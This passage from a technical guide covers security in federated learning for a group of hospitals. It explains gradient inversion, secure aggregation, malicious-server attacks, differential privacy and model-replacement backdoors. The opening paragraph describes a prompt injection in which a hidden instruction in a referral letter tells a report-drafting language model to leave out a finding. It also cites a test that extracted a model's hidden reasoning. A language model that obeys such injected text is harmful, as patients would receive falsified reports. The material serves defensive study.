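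Prompt injection, which could mislead the repair agent, can also arrive in a permitted request. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that drafts reports from the classifier's result and the patient's referral letter. Somebody could hide an instruction in the letter to leave out the finding, and an authorised radiologist could submit the letter without noticing the instruction. The model receives the hospital's instructions and the letter as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Crafted prompts can also extract information that the operator wants to hide. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers recovered a model's earlier hidden reasoning in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra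 with updated ones. The test covered one kind of attack, so the hospital should not expect the same protection against false instructions in a letter. It can limit the damage by allowing the language model only to save a draft, and by showing the radiologist the classifier's original result next to it.

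## Keeping participants' data from the server

The ten hospitals' threat model assumes that the research institute's administrators read every update. An administrator may be able to reconstruct training data from an update, an attack called gradient inversion. The attack's chance of success depends on the model, the data and how the hospital trains. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, hides the individual updates and reveals only their sum to the server. It works well if the server follows the protocol, but a malicious server can bypass it.

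### Dividing one gradient by another

The simplest form of the attack needs only division. A linear layer, a basic component of neural networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more parameter, the bias. With two inputs, one neuron of such a layer computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

During training, the participant works out how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. These numbers form the gradient. If δ is the gradient for the output y, the gradients for the two weights are δx₁ and δx₂, and the gradient for the bias is δ.

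If the input is (3, 5) and the output gradient is 0.2, the weight gradients are (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. A server that receives these gradients can recover the exact input by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient.

A second example in the same batch can prevent division from recovering the input. If the second example's input is (1, 9) and its output gradient is 0.3, the weight gradients add up to (0.9, 3.7) and the bias gradients to 0.5. Division then gives (1.8, 7.4), a weighted average of the two inputs. But many neurons are inactive for some inputs, and if a neuron responds to only one example in the batch, dividing its gradients still recovers that example's input.

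Dividing a linear layer's gradients recovers the input to that layer, which is the original data only if the layer comes first in the model. Most image classifiers start with layers of small filters, so a server that divides the gradients of a later linear layer gets processed features instead of pixels. According to *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey with its own experiments, a curious server can use such exact methods only on shallow models and single images.

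In a next-word model, each word in the vocabulary often has its own parameters, which change only if the participant typed that word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that the non-zero entries in a phone's update would therefore reveal which words its owner had recently typed.

### Searching for an image that fits

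For deeper models, the server can search for the data. It has the model it sent out and the update that came back, so it can test any guess:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient that the model would produce on this image.
3. Compare it with the gradient the hospital sent.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the two more alike, and repeat thousands of times.

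Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in 2019 and demonstrated it on fairly simple networks. NIST reproduces some of their results in its blog series on federated learning, including nearly perfect copies of training images recovered from four models. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues improved the search and extended it to larger images and deeper networks. They looked for the image x that minimises

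1 − cos(g(x), g*) + λ · TV(x),

where g(x) is the gradient for the guess and g* the one the hospital sent. The cosine measures whether the two point in the same direction, whatever their size. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search prefers smooth images to noisy ones, and λ sets how strongly.

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks rely on strong assumptions about the training and become much weaker without them. Many experiments assume that the participant puts all its data into one small batch and takes a single training step, so that the server receives an exact gradient. Under federated averaging, however, the server receives the total of many steps, each computed on a slightly different model.

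Du and colleagues measured how much the extra steps matter. A participant trained on four small photographs, and the server tried to reconstruct them with two attacks. One searched all possible images, and the other searched only images that a generator, a model trained to produce realistic pictures, could make. The table gives the perceptual difference between the original and the reconstruction, where 0 means none. The researchers consider reconstructions scoring above 0.1 unrecognisable.

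| Local training steps | Search among all images | Search with a generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 |

A hospital that trains on 6,000 scans in batches of 32 takes 188 steps to go through its data once, far more than the eight in the table. In a related test with ten small batches, an attacker who knew the participant's training settings did no better than one who didn't.

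Larger images and batches also protect the data. The attacks in the survey worked well on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and were less effective above those sizes. This is partly because at least one other batch produces the same gradient if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, so the server cannot determine which is real. A batch of 32 scans with 250,000 pixels each contains 8 million numbers, so the gradient of a model with 5 million parameters cannot determine it uniquely.

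In tests on nine models, Du and colleagues found that the attack worked mainly in the early rounds of training. For one model, the reconstructions were useless after about 15 of 100 rounds.

Even a successful reconstruction may lack the private information. The attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed. A generator makes it harder to tell whether the private information was recovered, because it fills gaps with plausible detail. In the hospitals' case, it might produce a realistic lung with a nodule that the patient never had.

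### Are scans safe from a curious server?

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) provides the most optimistic recent evidence. In its tests, the attacker had nearly every advantage: a single image, one training step and knowledge of the image's label. Only one of five modern image classifiers, Swin-T, yielded a partly recognisable picture at the normal resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that picture to noise. The attack failed completely against three models that locate objects in photographs when they were trained in the usual way.

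Small design choices sometimes determined whether the researchers could reconstruct images. They compared two versions of ResNet-18, an older classifier, that differ only in whether a normalisation step comes before or after each filter. They could reconstruct images from the first version but not the second, unless the participant computed the second version's update with normalisation fixed, as it usually is when a trained model is in use.

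Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable for modern, well-tuned image models. They exclude common medical-imaging systems, whose small networks, low resolution and use of the first of the two ResNet designs resemble the configurations they could break. They tested only one target image per setting and did not test attackers who have a trained generator. The research institute may already hold thousands of similar scans from earlier projects and could train a generator on them. Most of the team works for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software and benefits if customers consider it safe.

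Regulators have to make the same judgement with less evidence. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the models each provider sent might contain sensitive information that the other could conceivably reconstruct. The pilot was not extended. It used tables of patient data instead of images, so neither the regulator's caution nor the optimistic results for photographs settles the question for the tumour classifier. *SPEAR++* (2025), which removes some of the size limits of an earlier attack, still describes the conditions for a realistic threat as poorly understood.

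Each hospital runs many local training steps on large scans, which makes it unlikely that the scans can be reconstructed. Before relying on this, the hospitals should run the published attacks on their own model, including in its first rounds of training.

### Why text is easier to recover

Unlike an image, which can contain any combination of pixel values, a sentence consists of tokens from a known list. The server can therefore test every token on the list to find the ones in a participant's text. *DAGER* (2024) uses this to recover whole batches of text exactly, with a server that inspects what it receives but changes nothing.

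A language model first turns each token into a list of d numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the next layer is a table whose columns are mixtures of the embeddings in the batch. Suppose d is 3 and the batch contains two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In any mixture of these, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The server can work out this rule from the gradient and test each token in the vocabulary against it. A token with the embedding (2, 1, 4) fails, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, a token that isn't in the batch has practically no chance of passing.

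The server then puts the tokens in order. It takes a token that could start a sentence, tries each recovered token after it, and checks the result against the gradient of the second layer in the same way. It continues until no token fits. This works efficiently for models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-2, because a token's representation doesn't depend on later tokens. In models such as BERT, each token's representation depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to try complete sentences, and the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable.

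The method works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions, since otherwise every token passes the test. Larger models leak more because their embeddings have more dimensions. The table gives the percentage of words recovered from batches of film reviews.

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 (768 dimensions) | LLaMa-2 7B (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
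| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

With BERT, the attack recovered everything from a single review but only 37.1 per cent from a batch of eight.

Local training steps protect images well but hardly helped here. When a participant took 40 steps, going through 16 reviews ten times in batches of four, the server could still recover 95.4 per cent of the words. That share fell to 84.2 per cent when the steps were five times as large. But these batches were tiny, and a hospital that trains on thousands of reports between updates would soon exceed the limit on tokens.

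Organisations that adapt a large language model often freeze it and train only small added tables of parameters, called adapters, so the server receives much less information. Du and colleagues expected this to restrict attackers severely, but later results for text suggest otherwise. *DAGER* recovered about 94 to 95 per cent of the text from LoRA, a common type of adapter, when the adapter was fairly large. *MineGrad* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect recovery from LoRA gradients of four models in the BERT family, though its results got worse with longer texts and smaller adapters.

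According to *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026), adapters have been a neglected target because most earlier attacks assumed that participants train the whole model. Adapters make image reconstruction more ambiguous, so *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses a generator to supply information missing from the gradients. *SOMP* (2026) improves on earlier text attacks mainly for long sequences and large batches, where those attacks were weakest.

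If the ten hospitals later train a language model together on their radiology reports, they should assume that whoever runs the server can recover some of the text from any update computed on a small batch.

### Adding numbers nobody else can see

The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute the new model. Secure aggregation gives it that sum and hides the individual updates. NIST calls this kind of protection input privacy, because it covers what goes into the calculation but not what the finished model reveals. At Google, Bonawitz and colleagues designed the best-known protocol, which is intended for phones. They published it first in a short paper and then in a full version in 2017.

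Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, the mask. One adds it to its value and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked values. Everyone calculates modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 100.

Participants 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 5, 7 and 9. Participants 1 and 2 share the mask 31, participants 1 and 3 share 64, and participants 2 and 3 share 18. In each pair, the lower-numbered participant adds the mask.

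| Participant | Calculation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 31 + 64 = 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 − 31 + 18 = −6 | 94 |
| 3 | 9 − 64 − 18 = −73 | 27 |

The server adds 0, 94 and 27, gets 121, and keeps the remainder 21, which is 5 + 7 + 9. It can't learn anything about the 7 from the message 94, because with other masks any value from 0 to 99 could have produced the same message.

A real update contains millions of fractions. The participant limits their size, scales and rounds them to whole numbers, and masks each one separately. It can mask the number of training examples in the same way, which lets the server compute the weighted average.

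Any two participants can each combine their own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret number. Both then use that number to generate the same list of millions of random masks, so they don't have to send the list to each other.

### When a participant drops out

Suppose participant 3 loses its connection before sending anything. The server receives 0 and 94, which add up to 94, but the other two participants' values add up to 12. The masks 64 and 18 remain uncancelled in the total, so the server must obtain their sum, 82, and subtract it from 94.

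Participants prepare for this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of pieces can restore it but fewer reveal nothing. To share the number 64 so that any two people can recover it, participant 3 could draw a line that starts at height 64 and rises by a random amount, say 5, with every step. Participant 3 gives the first person the height after one step, 69, and the second person the height after two, 74. Together, they can work out the line and its starting height, but neither can do so alone because a line through a single point could start at any height. The real protocol uses curves that require more points and does the arithmetic modulo a large number.

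Before the round, each participant splits its private key among the others. If a participant drops out, the others send their pieces of its key to the server, which reconstructs the key and removes the leftover masks.

This repair can expose a participant's value to the server. If participant 3 was only slow, its message 27 arrives after the server has learned the masks 64 and 18. The server computes 27 + 64 + 18 = 109 and keeps the remainder 9, which is participant 3's value. A server could also obtain the masks by falsely claiming that participant 3 had dropped out.

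Bonawitz and colleagues therefore add a second mask, which each participant chooses alone and splits into pieces held by the others. With a second mask of 40, participant 3 would send 67, and the server's trick would give it 49 instead of 9. For each participant, the server must ask the survivors either for the pieces that remove the pairwise masks, if the participant dropped out, or for those that remove the second mask, if it finished. An honest participant never gives out both kinds for the same person.

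The protocol requires more participants to finish when the server is less trusted. Against a curious server, more than half must finish. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may misreport who dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some participants. At four fifths, no more than two of the ten hospitals could miss a round.

### What secure aggregation costs

Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 phones and about a million parameters of 16 bits each, a phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase arises because the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits, so every masked number needs 26 bits as well. With 16,384 phones and about 17 million parameters, the factor is 1.98.

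By the same formula, ten hospitals need 20 bits for each number and would send about 1.25 times as much data as they would without secure aggregation. Computing the masks is also easy for them, since each hospital generates only ten lists per round, while each of the 1,024 phones generates 1,024 lists, or more than a billion random numbers. Secure aggregation is therefore practical for the hospitals, although it stops the institute from examining individual updates for signs of poisoning.

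The protocol is vulnerable at the start because phones cannot verify each other's identities. The server passes on their public keys and could substitute its own, which would let it compute all the masks. The hospitals can prevent this by signing their keys with the certificates that zero trust already requires them to have. For phones, Bonawitz and colleagues accept the risk because the key exchange uses little code, which the operator could open to public audit, hand to a trusted third party or run on hardware with attestation. After an honest key exchange, an attacker who breaks into the server learns nothing about that round's updates, even with a complete record of the messages.

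### What the sum still reveals

Summing the updates of only a few participants does little to hide each one's update. If two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. Under the hospitals' threat model, one compromised hospital may share what it knows with the server's administrators, who could then subtract its update and get the sum of the other nine. The keyboard company poses a worse problem, because a malicious server could invent 999 of the 1,000 phones in a round and subtract their updates from the total to get the real phone's update.

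The sum can also contain readable data. If every participant computes one gradient on the same model, adding the gradients gives the gradient of one large batch. The method in *DAGER* should then work on the sum as long as the round's total number of tokens stays below the limit. Ten hospitals with 300 tokens each would contribute 3,000, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMa-2. The server could recover sentences without learning which hospital they came from, but a radiology report containing a patient's name would still identify the patient.

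In 2024 Ngo, Östman and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation gives only weak protection against membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. They studied a server that knows two possible updates from one participant, for example one computed with a certain patient's record and one without it, and uses the sum of all participants' updates to decide which one the participant sent.

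The large number of parameters explains why. Suppose the two possible updates differ in each parameter by only 1 per cent of the random spread that the other participants' updates cause. Nobody could tell them apart from one parameter. Across k independent parameters, the evidence grows with the square root of k. For a million parameters it is

0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 standard deviations,

which leaves practically no doubt. Real parameters are not independent, so the evidence grows more slowly, and a server rarely knows both candidate updates exactly. Still, the hospitals cannot assume that nine other updates will drown out one patient. Doing so reliably takes deliberately added noise.

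### When the server alters the model

The server chooses the model on which participants compute their updates, so a malicious server can design one whose updates reveal the participants' data. Fowl and colleagues do this by adding a linear layer near the input to sort the training examples. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) explains how this attack works.

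The server gives every neuron in the layer the same weights, so that they all measure the same property of a scan, such as its average brightness. It gives each neuron a different bias, so that each one responds only above its own threshold. Suppose three scans have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and three neurons have thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Neuron | Threshold | Responds to |
|---|---|---|
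| A | 0.1 | all three scans |
| B | 0.3 | the scans with 0.5 and 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | the scan with 0.7 |

Only one scan activates neuron C, so dividing C's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers that scan exactly. Subtracting C's gradients from B's before dividing recovers the scan with brightness 0.5, and subtracting B's from A's recovers the one with brightness 0.2. The subtraction works because the server also sets the following layer to uniform values, which makes each scan contribute equally to the gradients of every neuron it activates. Two scans blend only if their brightness falls between the same two thresholds.

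With enough neurons, the attack lets the server recover individual scans even when it sees only the sum of all ten hospitals' updates. Carletti and colleagues describe an extension by Zhao and colleagues that gives each participant a different set of filters, so the server can also tell which participant a scan came from.

A hospital that knows the agreed structure of the model will notice an extra layer. Boenisch and colleagues instead change the weights of an existing layer so that each neuron tends to respond to only one example in a batch. If the network begins with filters, the server must also alter them to pass the image on unchanged, which leaves unusual patterns in the weights.

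In another attack, described by Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese in 2022, the server sends participants inconsistent models. The target receives the normal model, and everyone else receives a version in which one layer has biases so negative that its neurons never activate. These neurons' gradients are zero, so for that layer the sum of the participants' updates contains only the target's update.

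In the example with three participants, suppose the server wants participant 1's value and makes the other two compute 0. Participant 1 still sends 0, participant 2 now sends 0 − 31 + 18, or 87 modulo 100, and participant 3 sends 0 − 64 − 18, or 18. The sum is 105, which leaves a remainder of 5, participant 1's value. The server learns it even though every participant has followed the protocol and all the masks have cancelled correctly.

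### Making the server prove itself

Sending participants inconsistent models is the easiest of these attacks to stop. Each hospital can hash the model it receives, sign the hash and send it to the other nine before training. If the hashes differ, no hospital sends an update. Phones have no trustworthy way to compare hashes with each other, but they can use the hash to help generate their masks. Two phones with different models then produce masks that don't cancel, and the server gets a meaningless sum.

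This doesn't help if the server sends the same harmful model to everyone, so participants have to inspect the model itself. Carletti and colleagues looked for statistically improbable weights, such as identical weights across many neurons, and for abnormal changes in the error and gradients during training. They report that participants could use these checks to detect four advanced attacks, some of which their designers had presented as hard to detect, without changing the training protocol. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the parameters before training begins and concludes that, with such checks, malicious servers are no serious threat to practical systems.

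That conclusion goes too far. The checks caught existing attacks, and someone who controls the server and knows how the checks work can look for changes to the model that pass them. SEER, one of the attacks that Carletti and colleagues analyse, learns its changes automatically and already satisfies an earlier detection measure that SEER's own designers proposed.

The checks also work better for the hospitals than for the phones. Carletti and colleagues assume that each participant keeps its own model from the last round it joined, for comparison, but most phones take part only once. A phone's training software usually comes from the company that runs the server, so a dishonest company could leave the check out. The hospitals can write or audit their own software and share what they find.

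Minimum group sizes are meant to prevent sums over too few participants. The hospitals' software could help remove masks only after at least eight hospitals have finished the round. It should count certificates from the ten known hospitals instead of relying on the server's count. The keyboard company's phones have no list of known participants, so a large minimum doesn't protect them if the server can invent participants.

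The institute could also run its server inside a trusted execution environment. Attestation would let each hospital check that the server had loaded a program that sends everybody the same unaltered model and releases only sums. This addresses every attack in which the server departs from the protocol, including those that no statistical check would catch. But the institute's administrators have physical access to the machine, so they could attack its memory bus. An attested server should therefore supplement the masks, not replace them. With the masks in place, an administrator who forged an attestation report would still receive only masked updates, and would have to get a harmful model past the hospitals' own checks to learn more than the sum.

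## Limiting what the shared model reveals

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the institute, but the finished model goes to all ten hospitals and perhaps later to outside clinics. Anyone who can use the model may learn something about its training data. Differential privacy limits how much they can learn by adding random noise during training. *FPLIER* (2026), a paper on a federated analysis method, treats secure aggregation and differential privacy as complementary because they address different threats. Its method uses only secure aggregation and relies on experiments to find settings that seem safe. This avoids adding noise, but a better attack could show that those settings are unsafe.

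### Two ways a finished model leaks

A model usually fits its training data more closely than new data, and membership inference exploits this difference. Suppose an attacker has a patient's scan and knows that it shows a tumour. If the model gives "tumour" a probability of p, its error on the scan is −ln p, which is 0.01 for p = 0.99 and 0.22 for p = 0.80. The attacker guesses that the scan was in the training set if this error is below the model's average error on its training data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports that this simple test works surprisingly well. If the training set contained only patients from a cancer trial, a correct guess would reveal a diagnosis.

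An attacker can target a federated system without seeing any updates. *Res-MIA* (2026) presents an attack that uses only the answers of the system's final model, an image classifier.

A language model can also repeat text it has memorised, so a keyboard model might suggest one customer's card number to another. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* cites work by Nicholas Carlini's team, which extracted social security numbers from trained language models. Training with differential privacy prevented the attack.

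### What epsilon and delta mean

Take two training sets, D₀ and D₁, that differ in one record. Training involves chance, so each set could lead to many different models. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the standard definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets and every set O of possible results,

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₁) ∈ O] + δ.

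Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The table assumes δ is zero and shows how sure an attacker who starts from even odds could become that a record was in the training data.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Attacker's greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |

Delta (δ) is an allowance for results that break this limit. It has to be tiny, because a program that published each patient's record with probability δ would still satisfy the formula. With 30,000 patients and a δ of 1 in 1,000, that program would publish about 30 records.

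In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) call a guarantee strong at ε = 1 and reasonable at ε = 10, provided δ is small. According to the table, an attacker could become practically certain at ε = 10. The label "reasonable" is therefore based on experience with actual attacks, which often achieve less than the formula allows.

### One scan, one patient or one hospital

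An ε is hard to interpret unless the project specifies what it protects, such as one record or all of a person's records. OpenDP's *The Local Model* uses the example of taxi records. Protecting each trip separately hides whether a particular trip took place, but may reveal roughly how many trips a passenger took. Protecting all of a passenger's trips together hides whether the passenger took any.

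The hospitals must also choose whether to protect single scans, patients or whole hospitals. If they protect single scans with ε = 1, a patient with five scans gets only the weaker guarantee of ε = 5. They should therefore treat everything from one patient as a single record. Protecting a hospital's whole contribution would hide whether that hospital took part, which is not secret here.

A keyboard company needs to protect each participant's whole contribution, because people type the same private details many times. Google's privacy guarantees for Gboard cover everything one device contributes, so a person who types on two phones gets weaker protection.

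### Clipping, adding noise and keeping count

To protect whole contributions, the project changes a round of federated averaging as follows:

1. Each participant clips its update Δ. If the update's length ‖Δ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit C, the participant shrinks it to that length: Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖). With C = 5, the update (6, 8) has length 10 and becomes (3, 4).
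2. The server adds up the clipped updates. It gives them equal weight instead of weighting them by the number of examples. Leaving out any one participant now changes the sum by at most C.
3. The server or the participants add random noise with standard deviation z × C to every entry of the sum. The noise multiplier z sets the strength of the protection. The server then divides by m, the number of participants in the round.
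4. The operator adds the privacy spent in this round to a running total and stops training before the total exceeds the agreed budget.

The fourth step often uses a related measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter is ρ (rho). If every round has fresh noise, each round in which a participant takes part costs ρ = 1/(2z²), and the costs add up. The operator can convert the total with

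ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

For z = 7 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one round has a ρ of about 0.01, which corresponds to an ε of 0.7. After 100 rounds, ρ is about 1.02 and ε is 7.9. The total ε increases with every round, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

Choosing participants at random would allow a lower total, because an attacker couldn't tell who had taken part. Google can't do this with phones, because it doesn't control when they are available. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses DP-FTRL, an algorithm that adds noise to the running sum of all updates and doesn't depend on random selection. Its guarantee is stronger when each phone takes part less often, so a timer kept each phone out for two to six days after it contributed.

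### Who adds the noise

The same protection can require different amounts of noise, depending on whom the participants are willing to trust.

| Who adds the noise | Whom the participants must trust | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| each participant, enough to protect its own update | nobody else | zC × √m |
| the server | the server, to add the noise and keep the exact sum to itself | zC |
| each participant, a share, under secure aggregation | most other participants, to add their shares | zC |
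| a program in attested hardware | the chip maker and whoever holds the machine | zC |

The first option reduces accuracy the most. With 6,500 phones in a round, the sum contains about 81 times as much noise as it would if the server added the noise.

Under the third option, each participant adds noise with standard deviation zC/√m, which is too little to protect its own update but adds up to the full amount in the sum. The ten hospitals assume that one of them may be compromised and might leave out its share. Each should therefore add zC/3, so that the noise from the other nine is enough. This method protects the trained model even if the server is malicious, as NIST writes, but only as long as the server sees nothing but the sum. A server that isolated one hospital's update, for example by sending out inconsistent models, would see it with only a third of the intended noise.

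Gboard used the second option in 2023. Google also trained two of the models with secure aggregation, but the server still added the noise, so users had to trust Google to add it.

### Gboard from 2023 to 2026

Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty Gboard models with differential privacy. Each training round included at least 6,500 phones, and the noise multiplier z was 7. They then ran live tests to compare the new models with the ones already in use. The table shows four of the next-word prediction models.

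| Language | Estimated phones | ρ | Previous model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.24 million | 0.48 | simple word statistics | +12.49% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 1.86 | simple word statistics | +7.82% |
| English (US) | 13 million | 1.31 | neural network without differential privacy | +0.11% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 0.45 | neural network without differential privacy | +0.29% |

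The last two rows are more informative because they compare neural networks with and without differential privacy. Accuracy barely changed, although users of the US English model picked its suggestions 0.39 per cent less often. Training the new models on public web text first saved about 1,000 rounds of private training in one test and probably made up for some of the noise.

By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. To get ε below 1 for the Brazilian Portuguese model, it used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each phone take part in at most two of the 2,000 rounds. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data now have differential privacy guarantees. The system it describes still uses a trusted server.

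Google's newest system moves the step that adds noise into attested hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones encrypt their training data and upload it. A key server releases the keys only to machines that run a particular published program, so outsiders can check how the program adds noise. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model with a ρ of 0.215 did about as well on typing speed and corrections as the production model, whose ρ was 0.641. Google calls this a privacy budget three times smaller. The paper gives no ε, but with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ the formula above gives about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one, so the improvement in ε is less than twofold.

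The gain comes mainly from better scheduling, because the program has all the uploads before training starts and can space them evenly. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each phone's data was used in at most three rounds instead of eight, and those rounds were at least 1,822 apart instead of 561. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

But the raw data now leave the phone, though encrypted. Google has widened its definition of federated learning to allow this, and now emphasises participants' control over their data rather than where the computation happens. The system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known weaknesses. An attacker who extracted an attestation key from such a chip might be able to read what people typed, whereas the older system exposed at most their updates.

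### The same noise among ten hospitals

The server divides the noise by the number of participants, which works badly when there are only ten. With z = 7 and C = 5, a value that suited one Gboard model, the noise in each entry of the average update has a standard deviation of

- 7 × 5 / 6,500 ≈ 0.005 for the phones;
- 7 × 5 / 10 = 3.5 for the hospitals.

The hospitals' model would get 650 times as much noise as the phones' model. To reduce it to the same level, the hospitals would have to divide z by 650, and each round would then add more than 4,000 to ρ.

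The hospitals can do much better by applying the protection to each patient rather than to each hospital. During local training, each hospital computes a separate gradient for every patient in a batch, clips it, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. The noise is then spread across thousands of patients. This method still requires enough patients, as a NIST exercise on genetic data showed.

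In the exercise, four participants trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants per plant. Some had about 50 plants and others about 200. Attackers had to work out which participant, if any, had trained on each of 73 plants. The table combines the results of de Carvalho Bertoli's attack with the accuracy of the seed-colour models in his own federated simulation.

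| Protection for each plant | Accuracy of the seed-colour model | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 93% | 53% |
| ε = 200 | 80–85% | 38% |
| ε = 10 | 16–47% | 25% |
| random guessing | about 25% | about 26% |

The attack did no better than chance at ε = 10, but the model had become almost useless. The noise still weakened the attack at ε = 200, where the formal privacy guarantee is practically meaningless.

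The organisers were more pessimistic. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) reports that the models resisted the most successful membership attacks about equally well at ε = 10, at ε = 200 and without any noise. The best attack on the most vulnerable participant's model was right 80 per cent of the time. As the organisers increased the noise, the models stopped being useful before their privacy improved. De Carvalho Bertoli's result at ε = 10 comes from one attack on 73 plants, so the organisers' comparison of several attacks is the safer guide.

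Genetic data are an extreme case. Differential privacy works best with many people and few measurements for each, but this dataset had few people and many measurements for each. The hospitals have thousands of scans each and can start from a model trained on public images, which reduces the accuracy lost to noise. They should still measure the classifier's accuracy at several values of ε and run membership attacks on each version before choosing a privacy budget.

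### A limit on poisoning

Differential privacy also limits what a poisoner can achieve. If changing one participant's whole contribution can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, changing k contributions can multiply it by at most e^(kε). *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses this argument to show that an attacker who controls a fixed number of training items can do only limited damage.

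Suppose that, without an attack, there is a 1 per cent chance that training produces a model that misses tumours on marked scans. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the chance is at most

- 1% × e¹ ≈ 2.7% with one malicious participant;
- 1% × e³ ≈ 20% with three;
- 1% × e⁵ ≈ 148% with five, which is no limit at all.

If δ isn't zero, *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) adds another term, which is about 11δ for three participants and ε = 1.

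The bound rarely helps in practice. Google's first Gboard model with a formal guarantee had an ε of 8.9, so a single phone could multiply the probability of an outcome by more than 7,000. The hospitals' guarantee covers individual patients, so k counts altered patient records, and a compromised hospital can alter thousands. The bound also assumes that malicious participants keep their updates within the clipping limit, which the server cannot check when secure aggregation hides individual updates.

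Experiments are not much more encouraging. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) calls the theoretical bound loose and describes earlier tests in which noisy training gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks but did poorly against backdoors.

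## How a compromised participant poisons the shared model

Access checks and differential privacy do not reliably stop a harmful update. The amount of harm depends on how much of the hospital's system the attacker controls and whether the attacker aims to ruin the model or plant a backdoor in it.

### False examples and false updates

In data poisoning, the attacker supplies false training examples but doesn't alter the training software. A technician at one hospital could add a small mark to 500 scans that show tumours and label them "no tumour". The software then trains on these scans as usual and computes an update from them. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the software or the message it sends, and can submit any numbers as the update. Attestation of the training software can help against model poisoning but not against data poisoning, because the approved program would process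 the mislabelled scans as intended.

Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, since the attacker could always send the update that false data would have produced. Averaging dilutes the effect of data poisoning. With ten equally weighted hospitals, each update counts for a tenth, and the other nine may change the model in the opposite direction. According to *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, honest updates might overwrite a backdoor in the same round that a participant submits it.

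If an attack lowered the model's overall accuracy, the hospitals would notice in testing and presumably discard the model, so they would mainly lose time. A backdoor is more dangerous because the model could pass those tests and be used in the wards.

### One update that outweighs nine

*How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2020) describes an attack now known as model replacement, in which one participant enlarges its update until it outweighs everyone else's.

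Suppose ten participants hold equal amounts of data, the server's learning rate is 1, and a parameter starts the round at 0. Nine participants send +1, and the attacker wants the result to be 5. If the attacker sends x, the new value is

(9 × 1 + x) / 10 = 5, so x = 50 − 9 = 41.

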